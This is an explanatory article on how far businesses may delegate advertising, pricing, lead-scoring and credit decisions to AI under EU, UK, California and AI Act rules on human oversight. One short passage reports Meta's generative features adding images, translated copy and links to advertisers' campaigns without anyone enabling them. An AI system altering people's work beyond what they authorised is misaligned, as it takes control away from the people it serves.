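# How far businesses can delegate sales and marketing decisions to AI under human-oversight rules

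## The sales and marketing decisions that software now makes

Delegating a sales or marketing decision means letting software settle the details within goals, budgets and limits that people set. A shop might give an advertising platform €1,000 and ask for as many sales as possible. The platform's software then chooses who sees the ad, how much to pay for each showing and sometimes the words and pictures. Similar software ranks potential customers, sets discounts, screens people for credit and answers questions in a chat window.

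Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts some decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of certain systems. In the US, the limits come mostly from consumer protection law, anti-discrimination law and a growing number of state laws. A single sale involves quite a few decisions, and whether a business can delegate each one entirely depends on what is being decided.

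### One sale, step by step

Suppose a shop sells an electric bicycle for €2,400, payable in instalments, and wants to advertise it on a social network. The shop sets criteria for who may see the advertisement, such as people aged 25 and over within thirty kilometres. This is called targeting. If 200,000 people fit the criteria but the budget is only enough to reach 10,000, the platform chooses which 10,000, and this choice is called ad delivery. Each chance to show the advertisement is auctioned among advertisers, so it also needs a bid, the amount the shop will pay. The advertisement also needs wording and an image, which may differ from one viewer to the next.

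A woman clicks on a shop's online advert for a bicycle and leaves her email address to get a brochure. The shop's customer database gives her a lead score, an estimate of how likely she is to buy, which may determine whether a salesperson rings her today or never. When she returns to the website, she gets a price, perhaps with a discount that another visitor does not get. She asks to pay in instalments, so a lender decides whether she is eligible for credit. Before paying, she asks in the chat window whether she can return the bicycle after a month. The reply may come from an AI sales agent, software that talks to customers or takes steps in a sale on a business's behalf.

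The stakes of these eight decisions vary widely. Bidding ten cents too much costs the shop ten cents, but if the lender wrongly refuses credit, the woman goes without the bicycle and may never learn why.

Most of the eight can involve profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Lead scoring does, and so does delivery when the platform predicts who will click. A discount that every visitor gets on a Friday does not. Profiling is separate from deciding, since a lead score is only a number until someone acts on it. But if the database automatically sends a discount code to everyone who scores above 70, the score alone determines who gets the discount.

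### Prediction, generation and agents

Three kinds of software make sales and marketing decisions. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as technical generations that arrived roughly a decade apart and are now used side by side.

Predictive software is the oldest kind. It estimates the likelihood of an event, such as a click or a purchase, and turns the estimate into a score or a price. Google's automated bidding uses more than 20 signals at the time of each auction, including the device, the place, the time of day and the search itself. The same class of model scores leads, ranks product recommendations and picks the hour to send an email. People still supply the outcome to aim for, the budget, often a target cost, and the record of past sales from which the model learns. If a shop counts brochure requests as sales in that record, the software will target people likely to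 request brochures, even if they are unlikely to buy.

Generative software produces text, images and video from material that people supply, such as a product page, photographs, a logo or brand colours. People can check the output, but it may soon change. Google's text tool, as Rijo describes it, refreshes its wording at least every 48 hours and runs a machine-written version only when a model predicts that it will outperform the advertiser's own. So a predictive model may be choosing among a generative model's outputs without a person checking them first.

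AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, such as setting up a campaign, moving money between advertisements, or taking a customer from a first question to payment. A person sets an agent's goal and limits and gives it access to accounts and tools. The advertising industry is still writing the common protocols that agents would use to buy ad space.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, learned how tight those limits need to be from an agent of its own. Three of its engineers wrote in October 2026 that the agent had worked in demonstrations but "started hallucinating", or making things up, in real use. Meta fixed this by taking away most of the agent's freedom, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. A fixed program of 1,300 lines now hands the work to 14 narrow subagents, and only one step in seven uses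 a language model's reasoning. About two-thirds of the system's changes go through without significant human edits, which is useful but still leaves people a good deal to correct.

### Degrees of delegation

Under the tightest oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a marketer checks every generated picture before it runs. Under looser oversight, the software acts while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a campaign manager might check the costs each morning and pause anything odd. Under the loosest, a person sets the goal and the budget and reads the results.

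A business will often use all of these at once, because approval only works for decisions that are few and slow. The automated shopping campaigns that Meta launched in 2022 tested up to 150 combinations of words and images, according to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026). A person could review those in an afternoon, but nobody could approve each bid, because the auctions finish while a page loads.

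Advantage+, Meta's family of automated settings and campaign types, is an example of the loosest degree. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material. Meta treats most of what the advertiser enters about its audience as a suggestion, and in practice only the location and the minimum age remain firm. The bicycle shop could still keep its advertisement away from people under 25, but "interested in cycling" would only be a suggestion. If the shop excludes even one placement from a campaign, such as Messenger, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status, though it keeps that status if the shop makes the exclusion across its entire account.

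Sometimes the platform, rather than the advertiser, decides how much to delegate to software. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, discovered that one of its Meta advertisements contained an illustration that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on a generative feature, which added the illustration to an advertisement that people had designed. Rijo recounts that Exverus, a digital agency, found translated copy, extra links and generated images in its clients' campaigns, sometimes where nobody had enabled the features, and pulled live advertisements to remove the changes.

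### The parties and their legal roles

Several companies are involved in selling one bicycle. The shop is the advertiser, and it may pay an agency to run its campaigns. A platform such as Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI sells the advertising space and runs the software that places ads in it. A software vendor supplies the customer database or the chat agent, and a lender provides the credit. The customer deals with the shop and may never notice the others. These chains can be long from the start. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT for 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), advertisers could at first buy them only through OpenAI's sales team, agencies or technology partners.

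Under data protection law, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. The shop is the controller for its customer list and lead scores, even if a vendor's computers hold them. The platform is normally a controller for the profiles it builds from its users' behaviour, and two companies that make these decisions together can be joint controllers. The EU AI Act uses different roles. The provider makes an AI system and the deployer uses it, so the vendor is the provider of the chat agent and the shop is its deployer. A shop that builds its own scoring model is both the provider and the deployer of that model.

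Meta's terms from 30 October 2026 make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change in their advertisements, including features that Meta itself turns on. This is the trade magazine Adweek's reading of the terms, as reported in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Such a clause shifts losses between Meta and the advertiser, but it does not decide which of them is a data controller, because that depends on what each does with the data.

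### How far delegation has gone

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned to automate advertising completely by the end of 2026. A business would submit a budget and either a product image or a web address. Meta's software would make the advertisement, choose the audience, recommend how much to spend and show different versions to different people, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. Marc Langenfeld, head of media for the agency VaynerMedia in the Asia-Pacific region, told the magazine that AI was "not a 'set and forget' solution yet" and that it had trouble describing products accurately.

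Meta seems to have largely fulfilled its plan, but it does not seem to have delivered the one-step version the Journal described, in which an advertiser supplies a picture and a budget. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* recorded that by the third quarter of 2025 advertisers could automate sales, app and lead campaigns from end to end at the outset. In June 2026 Meta announced a suite for which advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. In October it said that its business assistant, a conversational helper for advertisers, would gain the ability to generate creative material, update targeting and change an advertisement's budget, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*. Those abilities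 were still to come when Meta announced them, and as of September Advantage+ still required an objective, a country and a set of assets.

Meta said on its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its end-to-end Advantage+ products were bringing in more than $75 billion a year at the current pace. Its advertising revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so these automated products account for a little under a third of it. Marketing Dive reported that the equivalent figure for the products had passed $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the rise since then probably reflects the growth of Meta's overall advertising revenue, which was 27% a year.

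Software also makes decisions in the other two-thirds. An advertiser who switches off every Advantage+ setting still leaves delivery to Meta's ranking models, which sift tens of millions of candidate advertisements for each viewer. Adoption figures of this kind are generally hard to interpret because it is rarely clear which of the three kinds of software they count. For example, Meta's figure of 9 million small businesses using at least one AI creative tool includes any firm that has used the software once to generate a picture.

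AI agents are newer, but more than a million businesses use Meta's Business Agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, has an agent on WhatsApp that handles a whole booking, including vehicle choice, pricing and payment, although it may not set the rate itself. The review of content and advertisements is also becoming automated. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes a reported plan to shift more of this work at Meta from people to language models by the end of the year.

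### The withdrawal of manual controls

Platforms have been removing manual controls. In January 2025, Meta removed detailed targeting exclusions, which let advertisers exclude people with particular interests or traits. It has since closed its older shopping and app campaign types to new use. That also removes a cap advertisers could set on how much of a budget went to existing customers, and Rijo reports that the new structure has no equivalent.

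Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the date for removing the maximum cost-per-click field, which caps what an advertiser pays per click, from new campaigns that use its standalone automated bidding strategies. Older campaigns keep the field, as do "portfolio" strategies, which apply one bidding strategy across several campaigns, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Ads Is Removing Max CPC From New Campaigns*. Advertisers who submit bids through Microsoft's programming interface have until 12 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft says AI Max testers gained 8% more conversions*.

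Microsoft's reason is that a cap on click prices can contradict the advertiser's own target. Say the bicycle shop will pay €60 in advertising for each sale and caps its clicks at €1. The cap blocks a €3 click with a one-in-ten chance of ending in a sale, even though that works out at €30 per sale, half of what the shop will pay. But if the true chance is one in a hundred, the same click works out at €300 per sale, and the cap protects the shop. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Advertising removes Max CPC from new standalone bidding campaigns* notes that advertisers lose a direct safeguard against unexpectedly expensive clicks. They can still set budgets and target costs, but these apply to totals and averages rather than to individual clicks.

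OpenAI has gone less far. It introduced cost-per-click bidding in May 2026, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By mid-August, an automated strategy called Maximize results was preselected in eligible new ad groups, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* reported. OpenAI's help page, *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*, warns that the strategy does not guarantee any particular cost per click or per sale. It also explains how to set a manual maximum bid instead, but advertisers have to select that option themselves. Defaults like this reach many businesses, since ChatGPT Ads had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

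There are exceptions in fields where mistakes do more harm. In financial services, insurance, health, legal services, gambling and several other fields, Microsoft leaves automatically generated text off unless the advertiser asks for it, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Performance Max updates and other product news for January 2026* (2026).

### The business case

The best argument for delegation is that people cannot do some of this work. No marketer can weigh 20 signals in the time a page takes to load. A single shop also has too little data to predict well by itself, especially since 2021, when Apple restricted the identifiers that had let Meta follow people from an advertisement to a purchase. A platform can fill some of the gap with statistical models built on data from many advertisers. Small firms probably gain the most, because they have no advertising department.

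The measured gains are respectable, but they come from the companies that sell the tools:

- Meta reported a 12% lower cost per purchase for its automated shopping campaigns in 15 controlled comparisons, and 22% better performance without the targeting exclusions it was removing.
- Microsoft reported at least 8% more conversions (sales or other actions that the advertiser wants) for campaigns using all three parts of its AI Max system, but did not publish its working.
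- Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, had been setting up each campaign by hand and saw a 13% incremental lift in purchases after it adopted Advantage+. "Incremental" is the right thing to measure, since it leaves out people who would have bought anyway, but this is one customer that Meta picked for an earnings call.

Advertisers' spending is a partly independent check. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 12% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the number of advertisements it showed rose 14%. Meta attributes part of the price rise to better performance, along with the economy and exchange rates. The spending suggests that advertisers find the platforms worth the money, but it is weaker evidence about automation in particular, because many advertisers no longer have a manual option to compare it with.

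The argument from speed also applies much better to bids and delivery than to the later steps of a sale. A shop that sells forty bicycles a month could have someone look at every discount it offers. If it lets software set the discounts instead, it is saving wages.

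## Which commercial decisions fall under the rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people that software makes alone. The UK and California have similar rules. All of these rules apply only if there is a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved in it. To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer has to understand the output, weigh the relevant facts and have authority to change the result, so just clicking to approve it is not enough.

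Software alone can make most of the eight decisions in the sale of the electric bicycle, and most of them are about the buyer. How much the shop may delegate therefore depends mainly on which of them are significant. Getting this wrong can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### Decisions, rules and scores

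Neither the GDPR nor the UK's version of it defines "decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reads the word broadly in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes a decision as a conclusion reached by analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a rule a person has already set does not make a decision, as when it rejects payment cards that a shop has chosen not to accept. But a lettings platform's software does make a decision when it analyses someone's letting history, ratings and behaviour and then blocks the lease.

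The bicycle shop's minimum age of 25 is a rule in this sense, and so is a discount that every visitor gets on a Friday. Ad delivery is different because the platform evaluates each person when it predicts how they will respond. The discount code that goes to everyone with a lead score above 70 is harder to classify. A person chose that threshold, but the software calculated each person's score, so the ICO would probably call it a decision.

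Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information to the lenders who made the decisions.

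The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would be fully accountable for the decision, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low.

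If the bicycle shop's staff ring everyone who scores above 70 and nobody below, the vendor's lead score may well be a decision in the SCHUFA sense, even though people make the calls. It would still fall outside Article 22, because missing a sales call about a bicycle is not serious. A vendor of tenant or credit scores cannot make that argument. The judgment gives less guidance on a score that counts for, say, a third of the outcome, because the score in that case was nearly decisive and the court did not say how much reliance is strong reliance. UK courts may take the judgment into account, but it does not bind them, because it came after Brexit.

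### How serious the decision must be

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or affects the person "similarly significantly". A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or legal status, such as the loss of a housing benefit or the cancellation of a contract. Showing someone an advertisement never has a legal effect, so the argument about marketing is only about whether it affects people "similarly significantly".

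The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of a similarly significant effect: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities say in their WP251 guidelines, revised in February 2018, that a decision qualifies if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against people.

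The rules can apply even when little money is at stake. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a later case before the Court of Justice, began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

On advertising, the authorities start from the view that most targeted advertisements do not have a significant effect. Their example is an online fashion shop that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes. They then list four things that could change the answer:

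- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether it follows people across websites, devices and services;
- what the people concerned expect and want;
- how the advertisement reaches them;
- whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

The list is slightly odd because the legal test concerns the effect of a decision, while tracking someone across six websites concerns how the advertiser got its data. Tracking probably matters because an advertiser who knows more about a person can influence that person more. On that reading, intrusive tracking alone doesn't make a bicycle advertisement significant, but it counts towards significance when the product could do harm. The authorities give the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes out a loan and ends up deeper in debt.

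To help businesses judge whether the rules cover a decision, the ICO lists the parts of life it might affect. These are money, work, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, and behaviour and choices, which the ICO illustrates with "dynamic pricing or discriminatory offers". A decision can be trivial for most people but serious for a few, so the ICO advises businesses to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart. This is demanding for an advertiser with an audience of 200,000, because finding the few who are vulnerable may require more intrusive profiling than the advertisement did.

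### What a business may still automate under the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, and in SCHUFA the court treated this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. But Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable protections, or if the person has given explicit consent.

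The lender in the bicycle sale could try the contract exception, since the woman has asked for credit and the lender must assess her before agreeing. But the automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and the authorities read that word narrowly in WP251. They expect a business to show that no less intrusive method would work, which is easier for a lender with thousands of applications a day than for one with twelve. Explicit consent is a safer basis only if the woman could really refuse an automated decision, for example by having a member of staff assess her application instead.

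A business that relies on contract or consent for an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So in the EU, software can often refuse credit first, but a person must review the refusal on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, face stricter rules and generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

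### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently starts from a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the Commission wanted to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It also wanted a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The explanation for this second change appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February working draft that marks up the Commission's wording. The explanation also says that a business with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The lender with twelve applications a day would gain most, because it would no longer have to explain why a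 person could not read them.

The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22 early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), says they "appear to have been removed" from the Council's first compromise. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed that compromise but still recommended rejecting the whole package.

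Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, describes the position's GDPR amendments and does not mention Article 22 among them. A news summary can leave things out, so this is only modest evidence that the Council still wants to keep the article as it is. The full position is 179 pages long and numbered 14756/26, according to Rijo's (2026) *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. A business that plans to rely on a looser contract exception should check Article 22 in that document before spending any money.

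Nothing has changed yet. Talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's version. The Commission's idea is still in the original proposal, so it could return in the negotiations.

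### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The definition of a significant decision is much the same as before, but the legal consequence of meeting it has changed. The ICO describes the shift as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

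A UK business may now let software make most significant decisions without fitting them into one of three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A business also cannot base automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", which are pre-approved public-interest purposes that do not require the usual balancing of interests.

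One of the ICO's examples shows the difference between UK and EU rules. A bank profiles its customers' spending and repayments, and software decides in real time whom to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody reviews a case unless the customer challenges it. If the offer is significant, a UK bank can make the decision this way as long as it provides the safeguards. An EU bank would probably need explicit consent, because the customer never asked for a higher limit and the decision is hardly necessary for a contract.

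The restriction on sensitive data may apply to more advertisers than they expect. Language models can combine a conversation with browsing behaviour to infer things the person never stated, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for a bicycle that is easy on a bad knee has revealed something about their health. Using that information to choose a bicycle is still a minor decision, but the stricter conditions apply if a lender's software uses it to set credit terms.

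All of the ICO's readings are provisional because its guidance of 31 March 2026 is a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as groundwork for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In mid-November the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

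### California's exclusion of advertising

The regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in July 2025 apply to significant decisions, a term that "does not include advertising to a consumer". It covers decisions about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that already uses automated technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. It must notify people before using the technology, explain its logic to those who ask and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human.

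The first version of the rules was much broader. It would have covered insurance and essential goods and services, and it would have imposed separate duties for profiling used in behavioural advertising. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the agency removed all of these, mostly to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The agency says it may revisit the definition later.

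It also calls the new definition consistent with the GDPR, which is only partly right. The two overlap on credit and employment, but EU authorities accept that an advertisement can sometimes be a significant decision, while California's rules do not. An advertiser that deliberately shows high-interest loans to people in debt may therefore be making a significant decision under the GDPR but not in California, where the automated-decision rules would cover only the lender's decision on the loan.

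### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The EU AI Act works differently. It lists uses of AI that are "high-risk", and a system built for one of them attracts duties even if a person makes the final decision. The duties include human oversight by the deployer. Three entries on the list matter to sales and marketing:

- recruitment, including the placing of targeted job advertisements;
- assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except to detect financial fraud;
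- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot make that argument if the system profiles people, as nearly all targeting and scoring systems do.

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which deals with AI, has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reported these dates as the Council's position in March 2026, and KIberblick notes that the postponement became law in July. Software that targets job advertisements or scores borrowers would normally be stand-alone, so the earlier date is the relevant one for marketers.

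The laws differ in which decisions they cover. The table applies to decisions that software makes alone. Its entries for data protection law give the most likely interpretation, since few of these cases have reached a court.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | California, from January 2027 | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees an advertisement for a bicycle | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
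| Who sees a job advertisement | Possibly | Possibly | No | Yes |
| A personal discount on a bicycle | Rarely | Possibly | No | No |
| Refusal of credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A car insurance premium based on a personal risk score | Probably | Yes, in the ICO's view | No | No |
| A life insurance premium based on a personal risk score | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |

The car insurance row comes from an example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026). An insurer's software classifies drivers as safe or unsafe from the words and tone of their social media posts, then uses the result to set their premiums. The ICO counts this as an automated decision that needs safeguards. California took insurance out of its definition, and the AI Act lists only life and health insurance. A company that sells the same product in several places therefore has to classify its decisions separately for each place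 or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

### Hard cases

#### A film recommendation

When a video service suggests a film based on what a viewer has watched before, the ICO accepts that this is a decision based entirely on profiling, with no human involved. It still thinks a significant effect is unlikely, because the viewer loses little from a poor suggestion. Most product recommendations, such as a bicycle shop suggesting a helmet, fall outside Article 22 for the same reason.

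However, whether a recommendation has a significant effect does not depend only on the product category. On the same page, the ICO gives a different example, in which recommendations significantly affect behaviour by nudging teenagers towards unhealthy eating after profiling has identified them as more susceptible.

#### A children's game that prolongs play

An online game profiles children as they play and offers each one personalised advantages, timed to keep them playing. The ICO considers this likely to be significant. The players are children, the design makes them feel that they will miss out if they play less, and the company intends to extend their play without leaving them an active choice. These features must explain the difference from the viewer's case, since a child can stop playing just as a viewer can stop watching.

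No single advantage in the game, such as a free sword, would affect a player significantly enough to meet the test. The ICO reaches its conclusion by looking at the whole system. This is a broad reading of a law about "a decision", but it seems right for a product that works by repetition.

Safeguards such as the right to contest a decision are of little use to a nine-year-old who doesn't know one was made. The GDPR's preamble recommends against making significant automated decisions about children at all.

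#### A personal price

Suppose software offers the same bicycle to one visitor for €2,400 and to another for €2,280, based on what it predicts each will pay. A €120 difference on a bicycle that other shops also sell is unlikely to count as a significant effect under WP251, which gives the example of a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product or service.

The ICO's draft appears to set a lower threshold, since it lists dynamic pricing among the things that may significantly affect people's choices, but it gives no minimum price difference. Whether the person can get the product elsewhere and how badly they need it probably matter more than the percentage. Someone who drives to work could lose their job if they can't afford an extra €120 a month for car insurance. A price that falls outside Article 22 may still break consumer or discrimination law.

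#### A good offer that someone never sees

A shop uses scores to choose which customers receive a discount, and a woman with a low score never hears of it. If choosing the recipients was a decision, so was leaving her out, because the same ranking determined both.

Whether missing an offer significantly affects a person depends on what she missed and whether she could have found it some other way. Missing an offer for a cheaper bicycle does not qualify. Missing a bank's offer of a higher credit limit comes closer, but she can still apply for one herself unless the bank reserves it for customers it invites. The strongest case is a job that an employer advertises only on one social network, to people the platform's software selects, because a person who isn't selected has no other way to learn of it. Access to work is on the ICO's list, and the AI Act treats the targeting of job advertisements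 as high-risk. The evidence of discrimination in ad delivery is also most troubling for job advertisements.

Article 22 is weak here in practice because its safeguards depend on a person objecting, and people cannot object to an advertisement they don't know they missed. The ICO acknowledges that profiling is often invisible to the people it concerns. If women in their fifties never see a job advertisement, the employer, the platform or a regulator will have to notice by looking at the results for whole groups.

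### Does ordinary advertising need a human reviewer?

The argument that it does not can be set out in four steps:

1. A business must have a person review a decision only if some law requires it.
2. The laws on automated decisions impose requirements only for significant decisions.
3. Showing an ordinary advertisement to one adult and not to another is not significant, because the first can ignore it and the second can buy the product elsewhere.
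4. So a business may let software decide who sees ordinary advertisements, with no human reviewer.

The claim that only the law can make review compulsory is true of legal duties, although a business may have its own reasons to check. The claim about significant decisions is, if anything, too cautious, since even a credit refusal often needs only a human who is available afterwards. The AI Act is an exception because it will require human oversight of software that targets job advertisements, whatever the effect on any one viewer. Under that requirement, a human must monitor the system and be able to stop it, but does not have to approve each advertisement shown.

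Advertising is still subject to other rules. People in the EU can object to the use of their data for direct marketing at any time and without giving a reason, and online platforms there may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be children. Both rules limit what the software may do, but neither requires a human reviewer.

The strongest objection to the claim that an ordinary advertisement is not significant is that many small decisions can add up to a large effect. Suppose that each showing of a loan advertisement has a one in a thousand chance of persuading a man in debt to borrow. After 300 showings, less than a year's worth at one a day, the chance that he has borrowed is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The numbers are invented, and real showings are not independent, since someone who has ignored an advertisement 200 times will probably go on ignoring it. But if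 each showing were assessed separately under the law, none would count as significant, even if together they led the man to take on a new debt.

No court has settled whether hundreds of decisions can together meet the Article 22 threshold when none meets it alone. The article refers to "a decision", in the singular, which supports assessing each one separately. Regulators have read it less strictly. The borrower in WP251 "regularly" sees loan advertisements, and the ICO assessed the children's game as a system. It also seems more natural to say that the advertiser or platform made one decision, to keep pursuing this man, and carried it out 300 times. A lender or gambling company would be unwise to rely on the strict reading.

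An advertiser may also exploit people's vulnerabilities without meaning to. For example, a loan company might ask the platform for as many applications as possible. The delivery software may then detect that people who have recently searched for debt advice apply more often, and show them more of the advertisements. Unlike the designer of the ICO's game, nobody at the loan company intended this result, and the company may never find out about it. To judge significance, an advertiser therefore has to consider who actually saw the advertisement as well as its own targeting criteria.

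Article 22 protects a person from a decision about that person, so it is not suited to harm that is significant only when added up across a population. Some critics would also count this kind of harm, which is a fair criticism of advertising. If an advertisement makes a million people slightly less happy with their bodies, the total harm may be large even though no one person could claim a significant effect. Human review would not help much either, because a reviewer who looked at each showing would see a harmless picture of a shampoo bottle and approve it.

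## What counts as meaningful human involvement

A business can keep a significant decision outside the rules on automated decisions by having a person make it. The person's involvement must be meaningful and come before the decision takes effect. Otherwise a regulator will probably treat the decision as solely automated, and the business will need the exceptions or safeguards that apply to such decisions.

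Uber's fine concerned decisions made without human involvement. Its software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and closed some accounts permanently. These were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority that first received the drivers' complaint. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

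Most businesses are harder to judge because someone sees the decision at some point. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The legal tests side by side

The shortest test, in the EU data protection authorities' WP251 guidelines, is that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Rijo notes that the authorities want more than "a token review". By 2019 both the ICO and the EU authorities had warned against reviewers who "routinely" apply the software's recommendation, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019).

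Whether a reviewer "routinely" follows the software depends on whether they would have changed the result if the facts had called for it, not just on how often they agree with it. If the software is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 98% of the time. A record of 5,000 approvals and no changes is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer would never have changed a result.

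The ICO's draft guidance has the most detailed test. A person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

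A reviewer can meet just one of the second and third criteria. For example, a manager may have full authority to cancel an offer but no way to do it before the email goes out. The ICO also expects the person to meet the criteria for every decision, and the business to keep a record of how the person was involved. It warns that profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

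According to the National Law Review, California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the software's output, to analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The ICO also requires the reviewer to understand the system's logic, but California is more explicit that the reviewer must look beyond the output. Similarly, July 2025 guidance from the Dutch data protection authority has reviewers consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

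Before adopting its rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed them from technology that "substantially facilitate[d]" human decisions to technology that substantially replaces them. A lender therefore stays outside the rules if its loan officer relies heavily on a credit score but still meets the three criteria. In the EU, however, the SCHUFA judgment treats the score itself as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

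Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act covers more than the review of single decisions. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

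| | WP251 (EU) | ICO draft (UK) | California | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
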